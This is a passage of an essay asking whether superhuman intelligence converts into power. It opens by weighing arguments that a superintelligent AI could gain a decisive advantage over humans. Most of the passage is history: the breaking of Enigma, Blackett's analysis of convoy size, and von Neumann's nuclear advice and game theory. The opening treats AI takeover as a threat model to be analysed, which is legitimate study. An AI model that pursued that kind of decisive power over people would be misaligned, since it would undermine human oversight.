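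The broad definition is a good answer to anyone who thinks a superhuman AI would resemble a shy professor. It also makes physicists' lack of worldly power largely irrelevant to the argument, since physicists are not superhuman at charisma. But a mathematics-only system would lack most of the abilities the definition covers, so an argument about all of them together gives little reason to think that mathematical skill alone would convert into power.

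*How smart could a superintelligence get?* comes closer to giving such a reason. It says that strong superiority on "one or two dimensions" may be enough for a decisive advantage, and cites the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other peoples without any difference in brain design. The example shows that small advantages can matter a great deal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of cleverness. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards, tens of thousands of indigenous allies and the help of a smallpox epidemic. Without the allies, who joined him for reasons of their own, he would probably have lost, so Patel could use the same example.

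Elsewhere in the supplement, in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that greater intelligence "may not always translate directly into greater power" and that abilities can run into bottlenecks. They deny only that these bottlenecks must lie close to the human level.

### From Go to power

The rules of Go are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a program can easily play millions of games. A general can't replay a war, and a politician's opponents may change the rules when they start to lose. *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna, makes the broader point that some environments are better suited than others to the kinds of computation people understand.

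Yudkowsky accepts that Go is narrower than life, but sees no sharp break between them. He ranks learners by how broad a class of problems they can handle, starting with Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of landing heads. It can learn the bias of any coin, but it can't detect a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which a person can do. Yudkowsky places AlphaGo Zero in the same ranking and sees no strong reason why a more general system could not surpass human reasoning as AlphaGo Zero surpassed human Go players.

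But his own example shows why practice matters. If a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, Laplace's rule typically misestimates that rate by around fifteen percentage points after five flips and about three after two hundred. Political crises are rare and differ from one another, so even an excellent learner may have the equivalent of only five flips. Yudkowsky replies that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot of it. That is true, but results in Go don't show how much experience politics requires. Practice against oneself can also leave weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any professional, using a strategy that another program had found by searching for flaws in KataGo's play.

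Mathematics is much more like Go than politics is, because it has fixed rules and a computer can check a formal proof. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that a machine could far surpass human mathematicians at mathematics. Such a machine could find solutions that rivals lack. To turn that skill into power, it would still need somebody to state the problem and act on the answer.

Yudkowsky asked in 2017 whether a superhuman AI couldn't "crack the protein folding problem" and build biological systems at will. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely achieved the first in 2020, when it predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. But it learned from some 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over decades, and a mathematics-only system would have no such data. Building anything with the predictions also still takes a laboratory.

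Alexander offers a case where technical skill seems to have needed less help. Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, posted a design to a cryptography forum, kept a store of the currency and became a multibillionaire. This is probably the best example in the debate of someone making a fortune from cryptographic skill without holding office or having a patron. But Nakamoto also wrote the software and spent about two years persuading and helping early users. The first block of the currency's ledger contains a newspaper headline about bailing out banks, so Nakamoto plainly knew something about why people might want a new kind of money. The fortune exists only because strangers came to value the coins, and nobody has seen Nakamoto spend it.

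Sceptics can therefore accept that humans don't mark an upper limit and still doubt that more reasoning brings power. Patel's account of authority and trust is compatible with both positions. A reader replying to *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The question is fair, since intelligence may be necessary for power even if it isn't sufficient. Another commenter argues that human power goes to those who direct others because no one person has all the abilities a large project needs. Many copies of a very capable AI, the commenter adds, might not depend on such leaders. The commenter is again assuming that the AI has social and physical abilities as well as intellectual ones.

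Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that quantity of thought alone is enough, even within science. In a comment reproduced in *Just what is intelligence anyhow*, he imagines a mediocre scientist of 1910, who rejects relativity, atoms and evolution, working a thousand times faster. Davis expects thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthrough, yet he doesn't think Einstein was a thousand times more intelligent than this man. His example counts against relying on speed alone, but it also fits Grace's exception, in which a fairly small difference in ability decides whether anyone solves a problem at all.

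## Codebreakers and operational researchers in the Second World War

Grace's exception, a problem that defeats everyone except the ablest solver, has a real counterpart in the German Enigma cipher. In 1931 French intelligence recruited an employee of the German cipher office, who sold it documents about the Enigma machine. France had also had some of the best codebreakers of the First World War, so it seemed well placed to break the new cipher, as Foucrier (2023) writes, but it failed. Marian Rejewski, a twenty-seven-year-old Polish mathematician, succeeded within months of getting copies of the French material. The codebreaking that grew out of his work is probably the best evidence that mathematical skill can give a state an advantage over its rivals.

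The Polish Cipher Bureau ran a course in cryptology at Poznań for mathematics students who knew German, and in September 1932 it hired three of them: Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski. In *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, Rejewski credits his superiors with seeing the use of mathematicians considerably earlier than other cipher bureaus did. Britain's recruiters were slower to see this. According to a 1985 review in the London Review of Books, they found most of their early candidates in classics and ancient history, and they took two mathematicians, one of them Alan Turing, mainly because the two played good chess.

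### The doubled message key

The Enigma looked like a portable typewriter with 26 keys and 26 lamps. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped some pairs of letters, then through three wired rotors to a reflector, and back through the rotors and the plugboard to a lamp. The right-hand rotor moved one place with every keystroke, so the cipher changed with each letter. Because of the reflector, the machine divided the alphabet into thirteen pairs at each position and swapped the letters within each pair, so no letter ever became itself.

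A receiver had to know where the sender's rotors had started. Until September 1938, every operator on a German network began the day with the rotors in the same position, the ground setting. For each message he chose three letters, the message key, and typed them twice in case of bad reception. He sent the resulting six letters, turned his rotors to the message key and typed the message. In *Marian Rejewski and the First Break into Enigma*, Casselman (2009) calls this duplication "a fatal error".

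Because of this repetition, the first and fourth letters of every message concealed the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. Call the machine's swaps at the six positions A, B, C, D, E and F. Suppose a message has d as its first letter and v as its fourth, and the unknown letter behind both is x. Then A swaps d with x, and D swaps x with v, so doing A and then D takes d to v. An eavesdropper can see this without knowing x.

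Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, gives three sample openings: dmq vbn, von puy and puc fmq. Their first and fourth letters show that the product AD takes d to v, v to p and p to f. About eighty messages from one day were normally enough to complete all three products. On his example day they were:

AD = (dvpfkxgzyo)(eijmunqlht)(bc)(rw)(a)(s)

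BE = (blfqveoum)(hjpswizrn)(axt)(cgy)(d)(k)

CF = (abviktjgfcqny)(duzrehlxwpsmo)

Each letter goes to the next one in its bracket, and the last goes back to the first. Mathematicians call each bracket a cycle.

The cycles come in pairs of equal length, which Rejewski proved must happen when both of the permutations being multiplied consist only of swaps. Casselman gives an example with eight letters. Let S swap a with h, g with f, c with b and e with d, and let T swap a with d, b with f, e with c and g with h. If a line joins each pair of letters that S or T swaps, every letter has one S line and one T line, and the lines form a ring in the order a, h, g, f, b, c, e, d and back to a. Doing S and then T moves a letter two places round the ring, so starting from a gives the cycle (agbe). The skipped letters h, f, c and d form a cycle of the same length in the opposite direction, (hdcf). A full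 alphabet may form several rings, each of which splits in half this way.

Casselman calls this "not a deep mathematical fact", but it is almost enough to recover the message keys. Two letters that A swaps always lie in different cycles of the same length in AD. Once the codebreaker knows one such pair, it determines all the other pairs in those two cycles. The two thirteen-letter cycles of CF can therefore be matched in only 13 ways. On the example day, AD has 10 × 2 = 20 solutions and BE has 9 × 3 = 27, so there are 20 × 27 × 13 = 7,020 combinations.

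Rejewski chose among them by guessing at the habits of German operators, who liked keys such as aaa. In AD the letters a and s stand alone, so A must swap them, and a message with the key aaa must begin with s. He describes three such openings. In two of them the second letter lies in a nine-letter cycle of BE, whereas a lies in a three-letter cycle, so neither can stand for aaa. The third, syx scw, fits all three products. When he assumed that it stood for aaa, many other openings became bbb, ccc and so on. The Germans later forbade triple letters, but the operators then avoided even double ones, and that habit helped him too.

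### What the stolen documents contributed

Rejewski could now work out A to F for a given day, but he still didn't know the wiring of the rotors. He expressed each of the six permutations as an equation, of which the first is

A = S P N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ S⁻¹

Here S is the effect of the plugboard, N is the wiring of the right-hand rotor, and Q is the combined effect of the other rotors and the reflector. P moves every letter one place along the alphabet and accounts for the rotor's turning. The other equations contain higher powers of P. There were six equations with three unknowns, and Rejewski wrote decades later that he still didn't know whether anyone could solve them without more information.

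The information came from Hans-Thilo Schmidt, the German the French had recruited. In December 1932 the French gave the Poles tables of Enigma keys that included the plugboard connections. *Enigma decryption*, an account by Poland's Foreign Intelligence Agency, dates the delivery to 8 December. With S known, only N and Q remained unknown. Rejewski multiplied neighbouring equations together so that Q appeared in the same expression each time, and then eliminated it. Each remaining equation had dozens of solutions, but the correct one had to satisfy two of the equations at once, and from it he obtained the rotor's wiring. The Germans changed the order of the rotors from time to time, so each rotor eventually came to the right-hand position, where he could repeat the calculation.

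He also needed a lucky guess. The wires from the plugboard reached the rotors in an unknown order, which he first assumed followed the keyboard. When that failed, he tried alphabetical order, which was correct. *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history published by the American National Security Agency, reports that British codebreakers had never tried alphabetical order and were astonished when they heard about it.

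Rejewski thought he could have managed without the tables, at least in theory. He would have needed two days with different plugboard connections and the same or similar rotor settings. Such a pair should turn up within several hundred days, though the calculations would have been long. The biographical article *Marian Rejewski* cites the mathematician John Lawrence's less hopeful 2005 estimate that the method would have needed four years for a reasonable chance of success. That would have taken Rejewski to late 1936, still before the war. The article also quotes Rejewski's judgement that the intelligence material was decisive.

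So the documents may only have saved time, although a great deal of it. The mathematics was harder to replace, since the French had the documents first and made no progress with them. But Rejewski didn't control his access to the documents. Wilcox writes that Gustave Bertrand, the French officer who dealt with Schmidt, left the first batch with the head of Polish radio intelligence in December 1931. Rejewski saw it only after his superiors realised he would get no further without it.

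### Why the plugboard did not matter

Once they knew the wiring, the Poles could build copies of the Enigma, but they still had to find the settings for each day. The three rotors could be placed in six orders and each had 26 positions, which makes 6 × 26³ = 105,456 rotor settings. The plugboard, which at the time swapped six pairs of letters, could be set in 100,391,791,500 ways for each rotor setting.

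Rejewski noticed that he could find the rotor setting without considering the plugboard, because the plugboard only renames letters. Suppose the rotors alone would produce the cycle (agbe), and the plugboard swaps a with k. The current for k now enters the rotors at a, and any current that leaves them at a lights the lamp for k. The codebreaker sees (kgbe), which still has four letters. In general, the plugboard turns a product G into SGS⁻¹, which always has the same cycle lengths as G. C. A. Deavours, a writer on cryptology, proposed that teachers introduce this property as "the theorem that won World War II". According to *enigma design flaws*, an analysis of the machine's weaknesses, even thirteen plugboard cables would not have stopped this attack.

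The cycle lengths could therefore be used to identify the rotor setting. The cycles come in pairs of equal length, so taking one from each pair gives lengths that add up to 13, such as 10 + 2 + 1 for AD on the example day. There are 101 such sums, called partitions of 13. With three products, there are 101³ = 1,030,301 possible patterns, almost ten for every rotor setting. If all the patterns were equally likely, about nine in ten settings would have a unique pattern.

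Some patterns are far more common than others. Kuhl (2007), in *Rejewski's Catalog*, wrote a program to reconstruct the lost Polish catalogue of patterns and found that only 21,230 of them occur. Of these, 11,466 each fit only one setting, and about 92 percent fit ten or fewer. The most common pattern, with two thirteen-letter cycles in every product, fits 1,771 settings.

Kuhl concludes that on most days the catalogue left the Poles with one setting or a small number to check. His counts support this only if "a small number" can mean rather more than ten, because patterns shared by many settings come up on more days. If the Germans chose all settings equally often, the Poles could identify the setting from its pattern on about 11 percent of days and narrow it to ten or fewer on about 39 percent. Even the most common pattern shortened the search by a factor of about sixty.

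To make the catalogue, the Poles built a device called the cyclometer. It connected two sets of rotors, with the right-hand rotor of one set three places ahead of the other, and lit a lamp for each letter in a pair of cycles. Recording every setting took more than a year alongside their normal work. Rejewski recalled, in a passage that Kuhl quotes, that finding a daily key then usually took about twenty minutes. In November 1937 the Germans replaced the reflector, and the Poles had to start the catalogue again. In September 1938 most German units gave up the common ground setting, which made the catalogue useless against them. Zygalski responded with sets of perforated sheets, and Rejewski with a machine called the bomba. In December the Germans added two more rotors to choose from. This raised the number of rotor orders from 6 to 60, more than the Poles had the equipment to handle.

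In July 1939 the Poles gave Britain and France their methods for breaking Enigma and copies of the machine. Poland itself gained very little from breaking a cipher its rivals hadn't solved. Its army had read a good deal of German radio traffic for years, but Poland lacked the forces to act on what it learned, and Germany and the Soviet Union conquered the country in about five weeks.

### The bombe

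Turing and Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, joined the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park in September 1939. Turing saw that the Germans might again change how they enciphered their message keys, so he looked for a method that didn't depend on that procedure. Most German networks did change it on 1 May 1940, when they stopped enciphering the key twice, according to the online Crypto Museum.

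His method began with a crib, a stretch of German that the codebreakers guessed a message contained. Suppose the crib implies that w became e at the second position, e became t at the fifth and t became w at the ninth. The three letters form a loop. Write S(w) for the letter to which the plugboard connects w, and R₂, R₅ and R₉ for the effect of the rotors and reflector at those positions. Then R₂ takes S(w) to S(e), R₅ takes S(e) to S(t), and R₉ takes S(t) back to S(w). S(w) is unknown but has only 26 possible values. If the three steps return none of those values to itself at a given rotor setting, that setting is wrong, whatever the plugboard connections are.

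With one loop, roughly 63 percent of wrong settings would pass by chance. Each further loop through the same letter cuts the chance that any one value of S(w) passes by a factor of about 26, so with three loops only about one wrong setting in 676 passes.

Turing's machine, the bombe, ran through the settings and tested each one electrically. A current starting from one guess about the plugboard spread to everything the guess implied. At a wrong setting, the current normally reached all 26 letters, which meant every guess led to a contradiction. When it didn't, the machine stopped and the operator wrote down the setting for someone to check. Welchman added the diagonal board, which used the fact that if a is plugged to e, then e is plugged to a. According to Wilcox, this reduced the possible settings from thousands to a few.

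Harold Keen, an engineer at the British Tabulating Machine Company, turned these ideas into a working machine. The Crypto Museum dates the first delivery to March 1940, and the company eventually built about 210 bombes, each weighing a ton. Members of the Women's Royal Naval Service (Wrens) operated them. Setting up the connections and rotor positions for a run took 35 to 50 minutes.

Bletchley could not break the German navy's Enigma with bombes alone. The German navy used three additional rotors, and the British learned their wiring only by recovering them from submarines. Harry Hinsley, a history undergraduate who had joined Bletchley's naval section, suspected that German trawlers near Iceland carried Enigma machines. The British Academy's biographical notice of him describes how the Admiralty arranged to capture one. The material the Royal Navy took from two trawlers and the submarine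 U-110 in spring and early summer 1941 allowed Bletchley to read the naval traffic.

Mathematicians still mattered a great deal to this success. Sale's *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* quotes an appraisal of Hut 8, the naval Enigma section. According to the appraisal, Turing was at first the only cryptographer there who thought the problem worth tackling, and if anyone was indispensable to the hut, it was Turing.

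### How much difference it made

Hinsley later wrote the official history of British intelligence in the war. In a lecture, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) rejected the claim that Ultra, the codename for intelligence from the more important enemy ciphers, won the war by itself. Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from Ultra. The Soviet Union then survived the first German offensives without any help from Ultra, as far as he knew, and the United States entered the war that December. He was equally firm that Ultra made more than a marginal difference, because it shortened the war.

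Hinsley's best evidence comes from the Atlantic. U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June 1941. Bletchley broke the naval Enigma at the beginning of June, the Admiralty began steering convoys away from the U-boats, and the average fell to 120,000 tons in the second half of the year. Hinsley cites a calculation that this saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships, after allowing for the growing number of U-boats at sea. He credits Ultra with all of this success, but Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean in those months. Hinsley counts the move as an effect of Ultra too, since the Germans were reacting to attacks on their supply ships that decrypts had guided. It still makes the fall in sinkings a less direct measure of the codebreakers' work.

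On land the results varied more. In May 1941 British commanders in Crete had full details of the German plan of attack and still lost the island, though the Germans suffered heavy losses. In the summer of 1942 General Auchinleck believed that without Ultra the German commander Erwin Rommel would have reached Cairo. Hinsley thinks Ultra mattered less at El Alamein that autumn than the British superiority of about five to one in tanks and aircraft. The Germans had codebreakers too, and from January to June 1942 they read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, which helped Rommel.

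Hinsley's estimate of the time saved depends on a chain of suppositions. Without Ultra, Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, and the Allies would have needed at least another year to reopen the Mediterranean. U-boats would have held up supplies across the Atlantic, and the invasion of Normandy, which took place in June 1944, might have had to wait until 1946. Hinsley acknowledged that this was speculative. He also asked, without trying to answer, what the Allies would have decided about the atomic bomb, which matters a good deal to the estimate. The United States had usable bombs by August 1945, and if it had dropped them on Germany, the war there might have ended only months later than it did.

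Hinsley's estimates of how much Ultra shortened the war varied. The British Academy records that he called it a "war-shortener" and thought the war would certainly have lasted one more year without it, and perhaps two. In a 1993 talk at Cambridge he suggested two years, perhaps three, possibly four. The National's *Bletchley Park's contribution to Britain's Second World War effort 'overstated'* attributes the claim of up to four years to "some historians" and contrasts it with the view of John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of GCHQ, Bletchley's successor. Ferris thinks that people have exaggerated Bletchley's impact, and that German intelligence and codebreaking were better than Britain's early in the war. He told the BBC that Bletchley did not win the war, as many British people believe it did. Hinsley had said much the same, so the two disagree less than the headline suggests.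 An estimate of about one year seems easier to defend than one of four.

Even one year would be an enormous effect, but the credit belongs to everyone who made the codebreaking possible, including Schmidt, Keen, the boarding parties and the thousands of people who intercepted and translated messages. Nobody has a good way of dividing it, but the record does show that without a few mathematicians the others would have had little to work with.

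### The letter to Churchill

The codebreakers had no authority over the organisation that depended on them. By October 1941 a shortage of junior staff was holding up their work, and officials in London had ignored months of requests. On the 21st, Turing, Welchman and their colleagues Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry bypassed their superiors and wrote to the prime minister, Winston Churchill.

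The four codebreakers were asking for little. Their letter, reprinted as Turing, Welchman and colleagues (2004), *Letter to Winston Churchill*, explains that the section that sorted data for the naval work had stopped its night shifts, which delayed finding the naval keys by at least twelve hours every day. About twenty untrained clerks would allow the shifts to restart. Nobody had decoded all the German traffic from the Middle East since May, because they lacked about twenty trained typists. The navy had also promised in July to provide Wrens to test the results from the bombes, but none had come. The four thought their needs were too small for the people in charge to notice.

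Milner-Barry took the letter to Downing Street and handed it to one of Churchill's aides. The next day Churchill ordered his chief military assistant, General Ismay, to give the codebreakers everything they wanted "on extreme priority". On 18 November Ismay passed on a report that the staff were arriving quickly, though not all had come. The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park* adds that the letter caused tension at Bletchley, where the four became known as the "wicked uncles". Milner-Barry recalled that the shortages eased almost at once and that bombes began to arrive faster.

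The letter shows influence, since four men in their late twenties and thirties changed a prime minister's priorities in a day. But Churchill had visited Bletchley a few weeks earlier and already valued its work. Until he stepped in, the codebreakers couldn't get twenty typists, even though their results were saving ships.

They had even less say in how others used the decrypts. The review in the London Review of Books describes fierce disputes in the committee that advised the chiefs of staff, where each service interpreted the intelligence in its own way. The War Office was so pessimistic that it sometimes misrepresented the evidence. In 1944 Field Marshal Montgomery disregarded warnings about German intentions in the Scheldt estuary. The British Academy's notice connects this decision with the defeat at Arnhem.

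Turing's wartime work gave him no protection afterwards. In 1952 the police charged him with gross indecency over a relationship with a man, then a crime in Britain. He pleaded guilty and accepted hormone treatment as an alternative to prison. Alexander, by then GCHQ's chief cryptanalyst, testified to his character but couldn't tell the court what Turing had done in the war. Turing lost his security clearance and with it his consulting work for GCHQ. He died of cyanide poisoning in June 1954, and the inquest found that he had killed himself. The government apologised in 2009, and the Queen granted him a pardon in 2013. Rejewski went home to Poland after the war and worked as a clerk in various firms until he retired in 1967. Secrecy made matters worse for both men, because hardly anyone knew what they had done for their countries.

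### Blackett and the size of convoys

Other scientists influenced the same battle for the Atlantic with much simpler mathematics. From 1942, Patrick Blackett, a physicist and former naval officer, led the Admiralty's operational research, which studied the records of military operations to find out which methods worked. Late that year, while working out how much an extra escort ship was worth compared with an extra merchant ship, his group noticed something odd about the size of convoys.

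The Admiralty thought large convoys were dangerous. Convoys averaged about forty merchant ships, and the Admiralty discouraged any with more than sixty. But as Blackett later explained in *Studies of War* (1962), records from the previous two years showed that larger convoys had lost a smaller share of their ships. The larger convoys, averaging 54 ships, had lost 1.1 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the smaller ones, which averaged 32.

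This could have been chance, so the group looked for a reason. It found that U-boats were about as likely to sight a small convoy as a large one. A U-boat's chance of getting past the escorts depended on the number of escorts per mile of the convoy's perimeter. Once inside, a U-boat sank about the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, because it always had more targets than torpedoes. With the same number of escorts per mile, a convoy of eighty ships should therefore lose about as many as a convoy of forty, or half the percentage.

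Larger convoys also need fewer escorts per ship, because doubling the number of ships roughly doubles the convoy's area but makes its perimeter only about 1.41 times as long. If six escorts surround a forty-ship convoy, each guards a sixth of the perimeter. If two such convoys sail as one, their twelve escorts share a perimeter 1.41 times as long, so each has nearly 30 percent less to guard. Eight or nine escorts could guard the combined convoy as closely as before, and the Admiralty could use the other three or four elsewhere. The real advantage was probably greater, because escorts sail some way outside the merchant ships, and their ring lengthens proportionally less than the convoy's perimeter.

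The loss figures fit this explanation fairly well, with about 0.8 ships lost from each smaller convoy and 0.6 from each larger one. If these numbers had been equal, the larger convoys would have lost about 1.5 percent of their ships instead of 1.1, so they may have had other advantages, such as more escorts or safer routes. Blackett recalled asking himself whether he would send his own children across the Atlantic in a large convoy, and deciding that he would.

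Any competent schoolchild could follow the argument for larger convoys. Blackett's advantages were two years of Admiralty records and a post from which its officers would listen to him. He still needed several weeks to persuade them, and the Admiralty began to sail larger convoys in the spring of 1943. He estimated that the change would have saved about 200 ships if his group had thought of it a year earlier. The U-boats withdrew from the North Atlantic in May 1943, so larger convoys had little time to save ships while the danger was greatest. Hinsley attributes the U-boats' defeat to stronger escorts, aircraft, better radar and Ultra.

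Blackett had less influence on the bombing of Germany. In 1942 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, estimated how many German houses British bombers could destroy. Blackett thought the figure about six times too high, and Henry Tizard, another senior scientific adviser, thought it five times too high. Churchill trusted Cherwell, and the campaign went ahead.

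## Mathematicians and game theorists in nuclear strategy

After the war, military advisers took up game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In 1961 Blackett called its influence "almost wholly detrimental". *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) quotes this remark and his argument that if the theory had any practical use, investors and card players would have seized on it, and they hadn't. John von Neumann, who did more than anyone else to found game theory, also advised the American government on nuclear weapons for more than a decade. Many people have concluded that his mathematics shaped American strategy. If they are right, the Cold War is much stronger evidence than codebreaking that mathematical skill converts into power, because the theorists would have influenced what governments decided as well as what they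 knew.

### From Los Alamos to the missile committee

Von Neumann came to weapons work through the physics of explosions. By 1943 he was an authority on shock waves, and that September he began visiting Los Alamos, where the United States was designing the atomic bomb. One design fired one piece of metal into another. It later turned out not to work with reactor-made plutonium, because stray neutrons would set the bomb off too early. The other design was implosion, in which explosives drive a ball of plutonium inward from all sides. Von Neumann argued that a more violent implosion would also compress the plutonium, so the bomb would need less of it.

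He then helped with the calculations for shaping the explosion. A charge lit at one point sends out a spreading wave, so a ball surrounded by such charges would be hit unevenly. The laboratory combined fast and slow explosives so that every part of the wave arrived at the same moment, much as a glass lens bends light to a point, and the Nagasaki bomb used this design.

Mathematical skill rarely converts into power more directly than this. The problem was already stated in equations, few people could solve them, and a laboratory with thousands of staff needed the answers. But von Neumann didn't control how the result was used. In May 1945 he took part in a meeting of the committee that recommended targets. The committee put Kyoto first on its list, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, removed it.

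His advice on missiles had more success. In late 1953 Trevor Gardner, an Air Force official who wanted faster progress on missiles, asked him to lead a group of scientists, later known as the Teapot Committee, in forecasting how heavy nuclear warheads would be in six or seven years. The committee concluded that hydrogen bombs would soon be light enough for a missile to carry across the world, and powerful enough that it would not need precise aim. The distance at which a bomb destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of its yield. A one-megaton warhead has about fifty times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, so it destroys buildings about 3.7 times as far away, and the missile can miss by about 3.7 times as much.

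In February 1954 the committee recommended speeding up the intercontinental missile. Gardner, von Neumann and General Bernard Schriever made the case to Eisenhower in July 1955, and that September he gave the programme the highest national priority. *USAF's Missile Program*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, credits "wise men" who were listened to when the committee "said the job could be done".

However, a National Park Service history of the arms race reports that RAND, an Air Force-funded research organisation, studied the question independently and reached the same conclusion in the same month. So the United States would probably have built the missile without von Neumann, perhaps somewhat later. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Force’s Ballistic Missile Program* attributes the decision mainly to the hydrogen bomb and describes the Air Force as "energized by technology and not by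 intelligence data". Von Neumann's distinctive contribution may have been to make it harder for sceptical generals to dismiss a claim that other experts also believed.

Von Neumann's influence depended on his reputation, which he owed partly to mathematics. Few officials could check his calculations, but they could ask the physicists who had worked with him. Connections also mattered, especially for his last post, a seat on the Atomic Energy Commission. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had known him for years and was a trustee of the institute in Princeton where von Neumann worked. Eisenhower nominated von Neumann in 1954, and he took office in March 1955. In the spring of 1954 he had testified in defence of Robert Oppenheimer, the former head of Los Alamos, whom Strauss wanted out of government. But von Neumann had disagreed with Oppenheimer about the hydrogen bomb, and he kept the trust of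 both sides.

A comparison with Kurt Gödel suggests that mathematical skill alone would have done little for von Neumann. Gödel worked at the same institute and was arguably the greatest logician since Aristotle, but nobody consulted him about missiles. Von Neumann, unlike Gödel, worked on problems that the armed forces had and was excellent company. It's hard to say exactly how much each of these factors contributed. Los Alamos wanted him for his mathematics, but by 1955 his rise probably owed more to his reputation and friendships. His seat on the commission gave him actual power, with one of five votes on the production of nuclear weapons. He learned that he had cancer within months of taking office and died in February 1957.

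### The advice that presidents refused

Von Neumann also favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear force. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a notice of William Poundstone's book of that name, quotes him: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" According to the notice, Life magazine printed this in 1950, but the wording seems to come from the obituary Life published in 1957, so it may depend on somebody's memory of a conversation.

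This was an argument for preventive war, which differs from striking an enemy who is about to attack. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*, Silverstone describes the logic as "simply about fear of the future". On this view, if a rival is growing stronger, a war in five years will be worse for the country than a war today.

No president accepted the argument for preventive war. In 1950 Truman disowned a speech by his navy secretary in favour of it, and the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for similar talk. Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war in its security policy of January 1955, two months before von Neumann joined the commission. An opinion piece on the History News Network claims that supporters of preventive war never got into power in any major country during the Cold War. Von Neumann is at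 least a partial exception, although his seat on the commission gave him no say in when to start a war.

American Heritage notes that generals, members of Congress and Bertrand Russell were making the same case, and it failed for them too, so von Neumann's failure doesn't show that mathematicians in particular lacked influence. The contrast with missiles is more informative. Von Neumann knew more than the people he was advising about the technical question of whether a warhead would weigh one ton or five, but they had no reason to defer to him on whether to kill millions of Russians to avoid a worse war later. Gardner had also wanted the missile before he appointed the committee, while neither president wanted the war.

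There is little sign that von Neumann got either piece of advice from game theory. O'Neill cites the physicist Herbert York's account that von Neumann avoided game concepts when thinking about international affairs.

### The minimax theorem and what it needs

Von Neumann's central result about games dates from 1928. Suppose an attacker can strike one of two targets, the first worth 2 and the second worth 1. The defender can guard only one, and an attack on a guarded target gains nothing. The attacker's gain, which equals the defender's loss, is as follows:

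| | Defender guards the first | Defender guards the second |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes the first | 0 | 2 |
| Attacker strikes the second | 1 | 0 |

If the defender always guards the first target, the attacker will learn this and take the second, so the defender loses 1 every time. He can do better by choosing at random. Suppose he guards the first target with probability p. A strike on the first then gains 2(1 − p) on average, and a strike on the second gains p, since the second is unguarded whenever he guards the first. To make the larger of these as small as possible, he sets them equal, which gives 2 − 2p = p, or p = 2/3. The attacker's expected gain is then 2/3 whichever target he strikes.

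The attacker can do the same calculation. If he strikes the first target with probability q, he gains 1 − q on average when the defender guards the first and 2q when the defender guards the second. These are equal at q = 1/3, where he again expects to gain 2/3. So he should strike the more valuable target only one time in three, because the defender will usually be guarding it.

The defender can therefore limit the loss to 2/3, and the attacker can guarantee a gain of 2/3. By the minimax theorem, these two figures always match. *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches* states more exactly that at least one such pair of strategies exists in every finite two-person zero-sum game, meaning a game with a limited number of choices in which one side gains exactly what the other loses.

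The defender needs to know little about what the attacker is thinking for the guarantee to hold. If the attacker secretly cares only about the second target and strikes it every time, the defender still loses just 2/3 on average by his own valuation, though if he had known, he could have guarded that target and lost nothing. He does need a complete list of what the attacker can do. If he has overlooked a third target worth 3, the attacker can take it every time. He must also assign a numerical value to every outcome, including outcomes that nobody has ever experienced.

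Two-player poker meets these conditions, and Blackett eventually turned out to be wrong about card players. In 2017 Libratus, a program that used game theory to work out its strategy, beat four leading professionals at it. A nuclear crisis meets hardly any of the conditions. Both sides can lose almost everything, so it isn't zero-sum, and each side has reason to make promises and leave the other a way to retreat. Nobody can list all the moves or say how much worse it is to lose ten cities than five.

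A game theorist's answer can depend on values that mathematics can't supply. Suppose two countries can each strike or wait. Each values mutual waiting at 3, a war in which both strike at 2, and being the only one struck at 1. If a country values striking alone at 4, it does better by striking, whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. If it values striking alone at 2.5, it should wait as long as it expects the other to wait. The first case seems to favor preventive war and the second counts against it, although they differ only in how a government feels about having destroyed another country.

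The economist Alexander Field argued in 2014 that game theory gives little guidance about conflict. In *Explaining the long peace* (2017), the political scientist Frank Zagare replies that game theory has at least one logically consistent explanation of why the superpowers never fought a nuclear war. He may well be right, but explaining a known outcome is easier than giving advice before the outcome is known, because the modeller can look for payoffs that produce the peace.

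An early military example has a similar weakness. In 1954 Colonel Oliver Haywood analysed General George Kenney's search for a Japanese convoy in March 1943. Searching the northern route would give Kenney two days of bombing whichever way the convoy went. Searching the southern route would give him three days if it went south but only one if it went north. The northern route was never worse for the Japanese, so they should have taken it and Kenney should have searched there. Both did, which Haywood thought corroborated game theory. But Kenney made his choice the year before von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their book on games, so he evidently didn't need their theory. *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches* concludes that the earliest military applications had little or no impact on the study of international relations.

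### What RAND's influential work rested on

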